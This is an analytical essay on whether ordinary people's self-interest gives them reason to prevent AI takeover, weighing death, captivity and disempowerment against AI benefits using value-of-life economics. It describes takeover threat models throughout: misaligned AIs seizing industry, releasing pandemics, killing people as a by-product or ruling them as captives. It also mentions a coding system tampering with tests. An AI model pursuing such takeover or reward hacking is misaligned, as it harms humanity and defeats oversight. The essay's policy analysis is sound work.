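# Whether ordinary people's self-interest aligns them with preventing AI takeover

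## The claim, its terms and its premises

Many writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold that nearly everyone has selfish reasons to stop AI systems from seizing power. Such a takeover could kill people or end their control over their own lives, which hardly anyone wants, so a person could want to prevent it without caring about strangers or future generations. If this is right, almost every voter is a potential ally of AI safety. A good deal of planning depends on that support, which may never come if the claim is wrong.

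The philosopher William MacAskill stated the claim in August 2025 in *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go. He wrote that most people care much more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, and that this holds "on both their self-interest and their moral views". He included risks to their own and their families' lives among the dangers they care about.

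The idea is older than that essay. In a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that work against human extinction can be justified without a theory about the value of the far future, because governments already spend large sums to save the lives of living citizens. The idea has also reached party politics. On LabourList, a British site for Labour Party supporters, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) presented smarter-than-human AI as a danger to British citizens and said politicians owe it to their voters to regulate it.

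### MacAskill's argument from neglectedness

MacAskill compares two ways to improve the long-run future: Surviving, which means getting through this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all the value the future could have had, and Flourishing, which means making the future better if humanity does survive. People who try to do the most good with limited money often judge a problem by its scale, its tractability (how far extra effort would go) and its neglectedness (how little effort others already put into it), which depends partly on those other people's self-interest.

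MacAskill and Philip Trammell set out the steps in a supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They concede that threats to survival get far less attention than they should, even if one counts only the self-interest of people in the United States. But because most people do not want to die, MacAskill and Trammell expect them to put much more money, time and political attention into reducing the danger as they realise how large it is. They call this "latent desire", and estimate that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to reduce the risk to the whole country by a tenth of a percentage point. Flourishing lacks similar latent desire, since few people worry about whether resources outside the solar system will go to their best use. They therefore expect Flourishing to stay more neglected than Surviving, by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100, which they call a rough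 guess. A footnote in the collected edition, MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), narrows the claim a little. Ordinary charity probably improves the long-run future as a side effect, so the neglect applies only to some ways of improving it.

In a newsletter version, Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill went further, writing that a high level of risk would imply "some truly major failure of rationality" because people so strongly want to live and to keep control of their lives. For instance, the people who control superintelligent AI would have to be deluded about the danger or willing to risk their lives for a bit more power.

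That inference seems too quick. People who all want to survive can still rationally fail to prevent a disaster if each of them gains by leaving the effort to others. They can also knowingly accept a danger because they want the benefits that come with it. MacAskill's argument requires both possibilities to be minor, and he does not show that they are.

The claim's definition of catastrophe also differs from the catastrophe that people fear. MacAskill and Trammell measure survival against the best future that humanity could feasibly reach, and they count any future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero on that scale as a failure to survive. By this measure, a takeover could leave every living person comfortable and still be a catastrophe, because AI systems with worthless aims would hold everything else. A selfish person might lose little from such a takeover. MacAskill and Trammell's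 "this century" also runs to 2100, and most of today's adults will have died of ordinary causes before then, so self-interest covers only the risk that falls within their own lifetimes or those of people they love.

### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. LabourList's article describes it as the explicit goal of the leading AI companies. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says many people believe that within a decade the leading projects will be able to run millions of these systems at once.

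A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or even conscious. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals into code, so it may learn to pursue something that merely correlated with the reward. For example, a coding system rewarded whenever its program passes the tests might learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. An unintended goal is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could put a superintelligent one in conflict with people over energy, land or computing power, and the people might lose.

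In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will, and people can no longer take it back. For example, misaligned systems that run most factories and power plants might stop obeying instructions and go on building. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how this kind of industrial growth could kill people as a by-product, such as by boiling the oceans, if the systems cared too little about humans to make the effort to keep them alive.

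In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to seize power that others can no longer contest. A military coup with AI-controlled forces would be the crudest form. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a quieter one in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes. People go along with this because they are getting rich.

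Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them, whether or not they survive. Hadshar's contented voters were disempowered by other humans, but an AI takeover that kills nobody can also disempower people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that superintelligent AIs with a strong enough advantage could keep humanity alive using very few of their resources, and would choose how much to set aside. People might then live well, as animals in a well-run reserve do.

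"Ordinary people" here means people who do not build advanced AI, command it, or own a controlling stake in it. The term includes a nurse whose pension fund holds some shares in a chip company but excludes the chief executive of a leading AI company.

Narrow self-interest is concern only for one's own survival, health, income and freedom, while extended self-interest adds concern for one's family and friends. An eighty-year-old man with only narrow self-interest has no reason to worry about a disaster in 2050 if he expects to die before then. If he also wants his six-year-old granddaughter to live a long and safe life, his extended self-interest reaches almost to the end of the century. MacAskill's sentence mentions families, so he relies on extended self-interest. This is also the more realistic kind, given how people spend their money, but it gives them no stake in the far future that concerns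 MacAskill most.

### What it means for a person to be aligned

The word "aligned" usually describes AI systems. Applied to people and the prevention of AI takeover, it can mean any of these:

- **Aligned in stakes:** a takeover would be bad for the person.
- **Aligned in wants:** the person would want the measures that prevent it, such as a delay in building more powerful systems.
- **Aligned in action:** the person does something to bring those measures about, by voting on the issue, say, or giving money, or refusing a job.

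A person can have a stake in preventing an AI takeover without acting to prevent one. For example, a woman of seventy-two with a failing heart is aligned in stakes, because a takeover would probably kill her. But she thinks a takeover is unlikely, and she hopes that advanced AI will produce a treatment in time. A ten-year pause in AI development would very likely outlast her, so she opposes it and votes against the candidate who proposes it. Her position is coherent, and learning more about how bad a takeover would be would not necessarily change it.

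*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened. But it argues in general terms that those same people have a strong personal reason to speed AI up if they think the risk is fairly low, because AI may lengthen their lives. The numbers are open to dispute, but the essay does establish that what people have at stake is a separate matter from what they want.

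What people want also depends on the specific measure proposed. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion held in March of that year, David Moss suggested that people may find reducing the risk of extinction more attractive than "longtermist trajectory change" (efforts to put the far future on a better course) when both goals are abstract. But they might prefer promoting democracy to reducing risk from AI once someone proposes actual programmes. He added that his own team's early work did not suggest this.

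MacAskill expects society to mobilise money and political attention to prevent AI takeover. His evidence is mostly that people do not want to die or lose control of their lives, so his argument also requires a premise that this interest will lead them to act.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument that self-interest will lead people to prevent AI takeover needs these premises:

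1. An AI takeover would leave nearly everyone worse off.
2. The risk is large enough to matter to one person.
3. Prevention costs that person less than it is worth to them, including the benefits of AI that prevention would delay or forgo.
4. People's stakes are similar enough to unite them.
5. People see this and can act on it.

Premise 1, that nearly everyone would lose, depends largely on what one compares a takeover with. Almost any AI takeover looks bad compared with a future in which humans keep control of helpful AI and share the gains. It is less obvious that an AI takeover would be worse than a takeover by a cruel human dictator. Someone who is old, ill or very poor might also compare it with their present life, and they have less to lose.

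The size of the risk matters because everyone already faces background mortality, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. A danger that adds very little to that chance gives a selfish person little reason to act, even if it would be terrible for humanity. Self-interest and moral concern differ most when the risk is small. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of thousands of lives, but it hardly matters to someone who cares only about their own life.

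Measures to prevent AI takeover differ widely in what they would require an ordinary person to give up. Outside inspection of AI companies might require almost no sacrifice, while a halt of several decades could deprive that person of a cure. Premise 3 may therefore hold for inspections but fail for the halt, so it makes little sense to ask whether self-interest favours "AI safety" without specifying the measure.

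Premise 4 does not require everyone to agree, because a majority that cares enough can win an election. But disagreement over how much to give up to prevent a takeover would undermine the premise, even if both sides feared a takeover equally. For example, the young might be willing to wait for AI's benefits while the old are not, or citizens of one country might be ready to slow down while citizens of another hope to gain from going ahead.

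The last premise contains two conditions, and either can fail without the other. People may not notice the danger or may not believe in it. Or they may see it but face a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each person does better by leaving the effort to others. One vote or donation changes the risk very little, yet the voter or donor gives up all the time or money it takes.

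### What follows for strategy

If all five premises hold, the main obstacle to preventing AI takeover is ignorance of the risk. Campaigners should then explain the danger and wait for events to confirm it. MacAskill thinks "warning shots", meaning smaller disasters or near misses, could bring out some of the latent desire for prevention. Governments could justify strong measures by appealing to their citizens' own interests, without asking anyone to adopt a contested moral theory. People who care about the far future could leave more of the work on survival to everyone else and turn to questions where self-interest gives people no reason to help or a reason to resist. One such question is whether AI systems should have rights, which MacAskill and Trammell think living people may oppose for selfish reasons.

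Even then, altruists might still have reason to work on survival. In the March discussion, a participant writing as OscarD pointed out that a broad coalition makes work against extinction less neglected but also more tractable, because it brings allies. OscarD asked which effect is larger, and MacAskill answered that the effect on neglectedness is. By August he and Trammell had put Flourishing at 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving, and wrote that tractability and neglectedness roughly cancel. The case for Flourishing then rests mainly on its scale, which does not depend on self-interest.

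If the argument fails, the right response depends on where it fails. If many people, like the woman with the failing heart, would rationally refuse the sacrifices prevention requires, more information about the risk will win them over only if it greatly raises their estimate of the danger. Campaigners would otherwise have to find measures that require less sacrifice, or appeal to concern for other people and later generations, which is much scarcer than self-interest. Where people's stakes differ, campaigners would need bargains, such as public money for medical research in exchange for slower AI development. If most people already agree and the only difficulty is acting together, the useful work is on laws and treaties that bind everyone at once.

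Some of the people who once worked hardest on preventing extinction are already moving to other problems. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) reported that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, now focus much more on dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She suggested several possible causes, including better prospects for aligning AI and worries about American government, but was unsure how much weight the shift deserves. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a principled argument against making survival the sole priority, because people can shape the long-run future in other ways. It is sensible for longtermists to move to other problems if self-interest brings in enough new people to take over the work on survival. Otherwise, that work loses some of its few committed supporters without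 replacing them.

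## What an ordinary person would lose if AI took over

Premise 1, that an AI takeover would leave nearly everyone worse off, depends on what the AI systems do with people once they have won. For one person, the possible outcomes run roughly from worst to best:

- death, either in the takeover itself or in the years after it;
- survival in poverty or captivity, for instance as a forced worker, or in a sealed shelter on a planet that no longer supports life outdoors;
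- comfortable survival without a say, with a home, food, medicine and company, but with no human able to influence where the world is heading;
- survival with property and rights intact, in which AI systems hold decisive power but people keep their houses, savings and legal protection, and may be far richer than they are now.

Selfish people would want to prevent a takeover that would kill or imprison them, with rare exceptions such as a person who already lives in a prison camp. They would have little reason to resist a takeover that left their rights intact, and might welcome one that made them rich. It is harder to judge a takeover that leaves people comfortable but without political influence. Whether self-interest gives ordinary people a reason to prevent AI takeover therefore depends on how likely the worse outcomes are, and on whether a comfortable person would miss their political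 influence.

### Why an AI might kill people it has nothing against

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, gives the classic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He considers an AI whose goals give no weight to whether people live or die. More energy and matter could still help it achieve those goals. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It could take the energy stored in living things as well as the sun's.

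Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first, and that killing everyone may be easier than watching them forever. He also does not take the fact that humans keep cows as reassurance that an AI would keep humans. People keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into anything more useful. The number of horses fell sharply once there were cars, and those that remain are kept largely because some people like them.

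Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a very powerful AI could spend less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding against humans and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance that they would seriously inconvenience it. Another participant pointed out that even several superintelligent police officers for every human would take few of the AI's resources. Fear of a human comeback would therefore mainly motivate an AI that has only just won or might still lose.

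The argument that an AI would kill people for resources is stronger if the AI is completely indifferent to them, because any gain in resources then outweighs a benefit of zero. But Christiano guessed that the gain would be only between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, mostly because it could industrialise about a month sooner if it didn't have to keep the Earth habitable. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things it barely cares about, such as treating fictional characters well. An AI that cared even that little about people might spare them.

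Redwood Research suggests that an AI might have some motive to keep humans alive, either because some regard for them survived from training or because it expected other beings, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it. Redwood puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or it might never get round to such a minor task. Several AIs might also be racing each other for territory, so that one that slowed down to protect people would lose its share.

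Soares thinks that giving an AI even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also doubts that slight concern would protect the people who exist now. Humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and an AI that valued something like humanity might likewise replace existing people with an improved imitation.

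Neither side can test its guess, because the system does not exist yet. Still, keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources, which seems to me a real problem for anyone who is nearly certain of extinction. They must be confident that the AI's concern for people will be absent, misdirected or useless in practice. This is less reassuring about how people would live. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the whole Earth would take under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. The weaker the AI's concern, the more likely it is to choose a form of survival that few people would want.

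### Mass death without extinction

Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of all people would die, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. Much of this risk comes from industrial growth, which it gives a 15% chance of causing extinction.

The takeover itself could also kill huge numbers of people. An AI too weak to win safely might release a pandemic to weaken its opponents, or carry out threats to make governments back down, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill many more. Redwood Research guesses that, in cases where industrial growth does not cause extinction, the struggle kills a quarter of people on average. It gives about an 8% chance that many people die because the AI actively wants to kill them or alter them beyond recognition.

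Christiano also put the chance of billions of deaths at around 50%, but he thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems. Growing a few days faster hardly matters to AIs as a whole, but it could decide which of them wins such a war.

These numbers are uncertain. Redwood Research calls its notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered the estimate to about 20%.

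Whether a takeover would cause extinction matters much less to a selfish person than to someone who cares about the far future. A disaster that killed seven billion people out of eight would not end humanity, but it would give the average person a seven-in-eight chance of dying. For narrow self-interest, only the expected share of people killed matters. If that share is half, a takeover gives each person a one-in-two chance of dying. If Redwood Research's figure is five times too high, the chance is still one in ten, which is not much better than Russian roulette. For extended self-interest, extinction is worse than a disaster with survivors because it also kills all of a person's family and friends.

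A participant made the same point in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will die than about who controls the rest of the universe. Telling them that death is almost certain, if it isn't, would therefore mislead them about what they care about most. Soares replied that he thought people would find, on reflection, that they cared about more than pleasant lives for themselves and those close to them. He may be right, but then their opposition to a takeover would no longer rest on self-interest.

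### Captivity depends on people being useful

An AI that could profit from human work would have a reason to keep people alive, though not to treat them well. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson works out when an AI would have this reason. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips.

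If people cannot punish the AI or flee to a rival one, it can take everything now or take a regular share, as a tax. Robbery brings in more at once, but it leaves people with less reason and less ability to produce afterwards. Call the AI's gain from taking everything *S*, its yearly income after that *s*, and its yearly income from taxing *T*. Let *δ* be the value it puts on next year's income relative to this year's, between 0 and 1. The AI does better by taxing if

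*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose an AI that had taken over could either seize 100 units of zinc from people now and 10 a year from then on, or tax them 40 units every year. It would choose the tax if it valued next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He calls such a ruler a rational autocrat, and grants that it might be a rational slave-owner, which would provide food, healthcare and education as far as they raised output.

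Thompson presents this conclusion as hopeful, and compared with extinction it is. For an individual, though, the outcome is captivity or something close to it. The conclusion also depends on his assumption that *T* is larger than *s*, meaning that the AI earns more each year by taxing people than it could after ruining them. If it could clear the land, put robots on it and collect 50 units a year, it would gain by robbery however patient it was. Patience would then make robbery more attractive, because a patient AI would put more value on the robots' higher output in future years.

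The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that an AI has reason to rule over people only if it is strong enough to overpower them but still has a use for their labour or something to fear from them. He calls this range a Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. A more powerful AI, with no use for people and nothing to fear from them, might leave them alone, but it could also take the resources they live on.

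### Whether AIs would rather trade

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks that AIs with unintended goals would be more likely to join the economy than to take over by force. If the law let them own property and sell their labour, they could earn what they wanted without the losses and risks of a war. People would live on their investments, pensions and state benefits, and might grow much richer even as their share of the world's wealth shrank.

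He also thinks AIs would have a selfish reason to respect human property. They would need property rights to protect them from each other, and if they robbed humans, each AI would have to worry about being robbed next. He points out that societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, even though the very old could hardly resist.

In this future, people would keep their rights and property. The outcome may not count as a takeover, since people would have sold much of their power willingly, and Redwood Research's definition excludes power that AIs acquire through deals they largely honor. If Barnett is right, misaligned AI threatens ordinary people much less than Soares believes.

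*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a related argument using game theory. In its model, a side that attacks an unsuspecting opponent gets 5,000 points and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A single round of trade earns each side only 3 points, but trade can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 rounds each side has earned more than it would have from a successful attack. The paper therefore proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because this trade could not start without enforceable contracts.

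Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out discounting, though an AI may value later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but that holds only for a very patient AI. If an AI values each round at less than 99.94% of the one before, even endless trade is worth less than 5,000 to it, and a surprise attack is worth more. Mutual attack also remains stable in their model, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. They acknowledge this and hope that legal rights would help each side trust the other.

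The more serious objection is that people may have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour would lose $500 of work by spending half an hour on her own tax return, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might likewise hire humans to look after its computers.

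But an AI, unlike the lawyer, can copy itself. If a copy of the lawyer would do the return for $10, the accountant can charge no more than $10, and human wages could fall below the cost of keeping a human alive. Comparative advantage also explains why trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not why it is better than robbing them. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour loses all value, their proposed rights will stop protecting people once any useful resources have changed hands. They also accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate.

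Land and shares would still be valuable after a takeover, but owners' claims to them depend on courts and police, which AIs would then control. Barnett compares humans in this position with the very old, but the comparison is limited because younger people expect to be old one day and many love their parents. He replies that AIs will also grow old, as newer models make them obsolete. Even so, AIs could protect one another's property without protecting that of humans. As a participant in the discussion of Soares's essay noted, colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered other peoples.

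The terms of any bargain depend on how much the AI would lose by going to war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AI instead had a 99.9% chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.1% of resources, it would expect about 99.8% from fighting, and people could bargain for at most about 0.2%.

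If the economy grew to a thousand times its current size, 0.2% of it would be twice everything people have now. But people would have to survive while it grew, and housing eight billion of them at Bangladesh's population density would take about 4% of the world's land, not counting farmland.

Trade could therefore protect people well while AIs are strong but still need people or have reason to avoid fighting them. It offers little protection after that, and many people alive today could live to see both periods.

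### The labourer and the king

Imagine a farm labourer in a kingdom without a parliament. She rents a cottage, works another man's fields, and has never influenced a government decision or met anyone who has. A foreign king is about to take the throne. He will keep the same taxes and courts, and the price of bread will not change. Does she lose anything?

It is hard to see what an ordinary person would lose from the takeover itself. Power over her would pass from one stranger to another. She might feel insulted on her country's behalf, but that would not harm her health, income or daily freedom.

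A villager may have good reason to dread the news that a foreign king has overthrown her country's dynasty. His army might march through her village, or he might break his word and double the taxes. Her grandchildren might have won the vote under the old dynasty and might not under the new one. These losses would accompany or follow the change of ruler, and she should care about them in proportion to their likelihood. If someone could assure her that none of them would happen, she could stop worrying and go back to work.

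If AI took over, an ordinary person would lose the protection of being needed by whoever rules. A peasant keeps that protection when a foreign king replaces her own, because both kings depend on the grain she grows and fill their armies with her brothers. A king who starved his labourers would soon run short of food. But if the new king had machines that could plough and fight, he would no longer need her. Even though her political influence hadn't changed, she would have only his goodwill to rely on if he promised to keep her taxes the same. An AI ruler would not need her either, nor would a human elite with such machines.

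Unlike the labourer, most readers of this report have a vote. A single vote is worth very little money to the person who holds it. If it has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $10,000 to the voter, the vote is worth a tenth of a cent.

But an AI takeover would end everyone's influence at once. Suppose that, without elections, the chance that a bad government will ruin this voter rises by five percentage points, and that she would pay $200,000 to avoid ruin. Living among people who can vote is then worth $10,000 to her, ten million times the value of her own ballot. These figures are invented, but the gap would be large with any plausible figures. Even a person who never votes can therefore have a strong selfish interest in living under a government that voters can remove.

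All this treats political control as insurance, but losing it might also be bad in itself. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that AI could cause. In domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. People who live comfortably but have no say are disenfranchised and probably dominated, but not incapacitated. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth and flourish there while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He mostly sets aside whether such losses are bad, though he remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

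The philosopher Philip Pettit, on whose work Bales draws, holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. On that view, a citizen of a democracy would lose freedom if AI took over and left her comfortable but without a say in how she was ruled. But the labourer would lose nothing even by Pettit's standard, because she was already at a king's mercy. Many people now living under dictatorships are in the same position.

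I suspect most people would pay less for a say in how they are ruled, if it brought no other benefit, than they would to cure a parent's dementia. People do care who rules them, and some have died for their country's independence. But they may have been fighting for their compatriots or descendants, or because they expected foreigners to rule badly, so their deaths don't show how much one person would pay for the say alone.

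Many people might accept a comfortable life without a say in how society is run if they could be sure the comfort would last. After an AI takeover, nobody could assure them of that. The AI might keep its promise of comfort for a thousand years or break it within a week, and people would have no way to enforce it.

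## What lower risk is worth to a person who counts only their own interests

Supporting premise 2, that the risk is large enough to matter to one person, requires an estimate of the risk and a measure of how much it matters. Economists measure how much a risk matters by what people will pay for safety. People who have never thought about AI takeover still put a price on danger when they buy a smoke alarm or take a dangerous job because it pays more.

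### The value of a statistical life

The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people are each willing to pay $50 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $5 million. In general, this value is the amount a person will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, stresses that its figures describe what people pay for small reductions in risk.

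Researchers obtain such figures by asking people, or by observing what they buy and how much extra pay they accept for risky work. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value for each base year, rising from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the EPA would stop counting the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution. This policy does not change how much people would pay to stay alive.

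A round $10 million is easier to work with and slightly conservative. At that value, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of death is worth 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000, to one American. To 340 million Americans it is worth $3.4 trillion, about 12% of annual GDP. MacAskill and Trammell estimate that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a cut of this size, which is therefore a modest estimate.

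### A 1% chance of dying within a decade

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

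Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that kills five billion people out of nine billion gives the average person a five-in-nine chance of dying, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years. Over the same decade, 6.45% of Americans will die of all other causes. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the 1% risk is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

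AI accounts for a little over half of this. Ord's 10% per century is about 1.05% per decade, and five-ninths of that is 0.58%. Ord's figure also includes futures in which people survive but lose all power, whereas Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of mass death. The error is small if Redwood Research is right that a takeover would kill about half of all people, because half is close to five-ninths.

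Their proposed measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI alignment and governance. They expect a decade of these measures to cost less than $400 billion, about $1,200 per American, and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of dying in one would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which is worth $5,500 if a statistical life is valued at $10 million.

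Shulman and Thornley's own estimate is more conservative. Cutting the risk by 0.055 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range in 2021, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays immediately and the benefit arrives ten years later, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth about $517 billion to them.

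The weakest number here is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours in 2025 and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They think one in two hundred is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. But on the cautious assumptions the margin is thin, and living Americans would do better to keep their money if the measures work in fewer than about one world in 1,300.

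Most of that money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, or about $30 per American over the decade. At $10 million per life, a three-in-a-million cut in one person's risk of death is worth $30. The research would therefore be worth the money even if it removed only about a two-thousandth of the 0.58% risk from AI.

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of the argument for two reasons. First, many people do not believe that it would be a great moral loss if later generations never existed. Second, those who do believe it should in principle accept extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would reject a government that demanded them. Shulman and Thornley also think that leaving future people out reduces safety only slightly, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test that counts only living people, and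 each additional measure has less risk left to remove.

They recognise that self-interest does not justify every precaution. A refuge in which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation might matter enormously for the far future, but it is nearly worthless to the average American, who would not be in it. They also count paying researchers to do something else, in order to slow technologies that are even slightly dangerous, among the extreme measures that voters would not accept. Their argument therefore supports cheap safety work, but it does not show that self-interest favours halting AI, which would also deprive people of the benefits AI might have brought them.

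### Newer estimates of the risk

Ord's figures date from before ChatGPT. For nuclear war and pandemics, Shulman and Thornley add 2025 forecasts from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. These imply an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, and a 7.6% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen will have reduced the world's population by at least a tenth.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects more recent estimates for AI. In March 2026 Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points of that due to AI. Growiec and Prettner, both economists, warn that such forecasts probably lean towards optimism, because forecasters who put the risk too low would not lose points if everyone died. They also list estimates of below 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, 0.38% from "superforecasters"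 (people with a record of accurate predictions), 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction.

Here is what some of these estimates mean for one American, if the risk is the same in every decade and the catastrophe kills everyone:

| Estimate of the risk from AI | Total risk | Risk in one decade | Value of removing one decade's risk, at $10 million per life |
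|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | under 0.01% by 2100 | under 0.0014% | under $140 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | $5,000 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | $40,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% in a century | 1% | $100,000 |
| Hinton | 50% by 2100 | 9% | $900,000 |

If a takeover would kill half of all people, the values in the last column should be halved. But the risk may come early, which would make the values larger. In April 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people would arrive in 2032. If the whole 3% risk falls within the next ten years, removing it is worth $300,000 to one person rather than $40,000.

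Premise 2 therefore holds for the average American on every estimate in the table except LeCun's. An AI risk of 0.4% per decade would add about a sixteenth to the ordinary chance of dying. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% is about two-fifths of the risk of dying in a car accident, which people pay to reduce by buying airbags.

### What the Covid response suggests

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk with the pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans cut back their activity so much in response that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, as many experts believe, similar spending on safety might make sense. Jones acknowledges that nobody showed 4% to be the right amount. It looks low by the value of a statistical life. By that measure, avoiding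 a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person.

The same sum for a 1% risk gives $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Over two decades, that would justify 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk. To allow for spending that removes only part of it, Jones builds a model of one representative person who gives no weight to future generations. The person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

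*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*,

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of life if the person survives, and *β* is the weight on the future relative to the present. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes *v* to be about 180, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 2% of income on safety.

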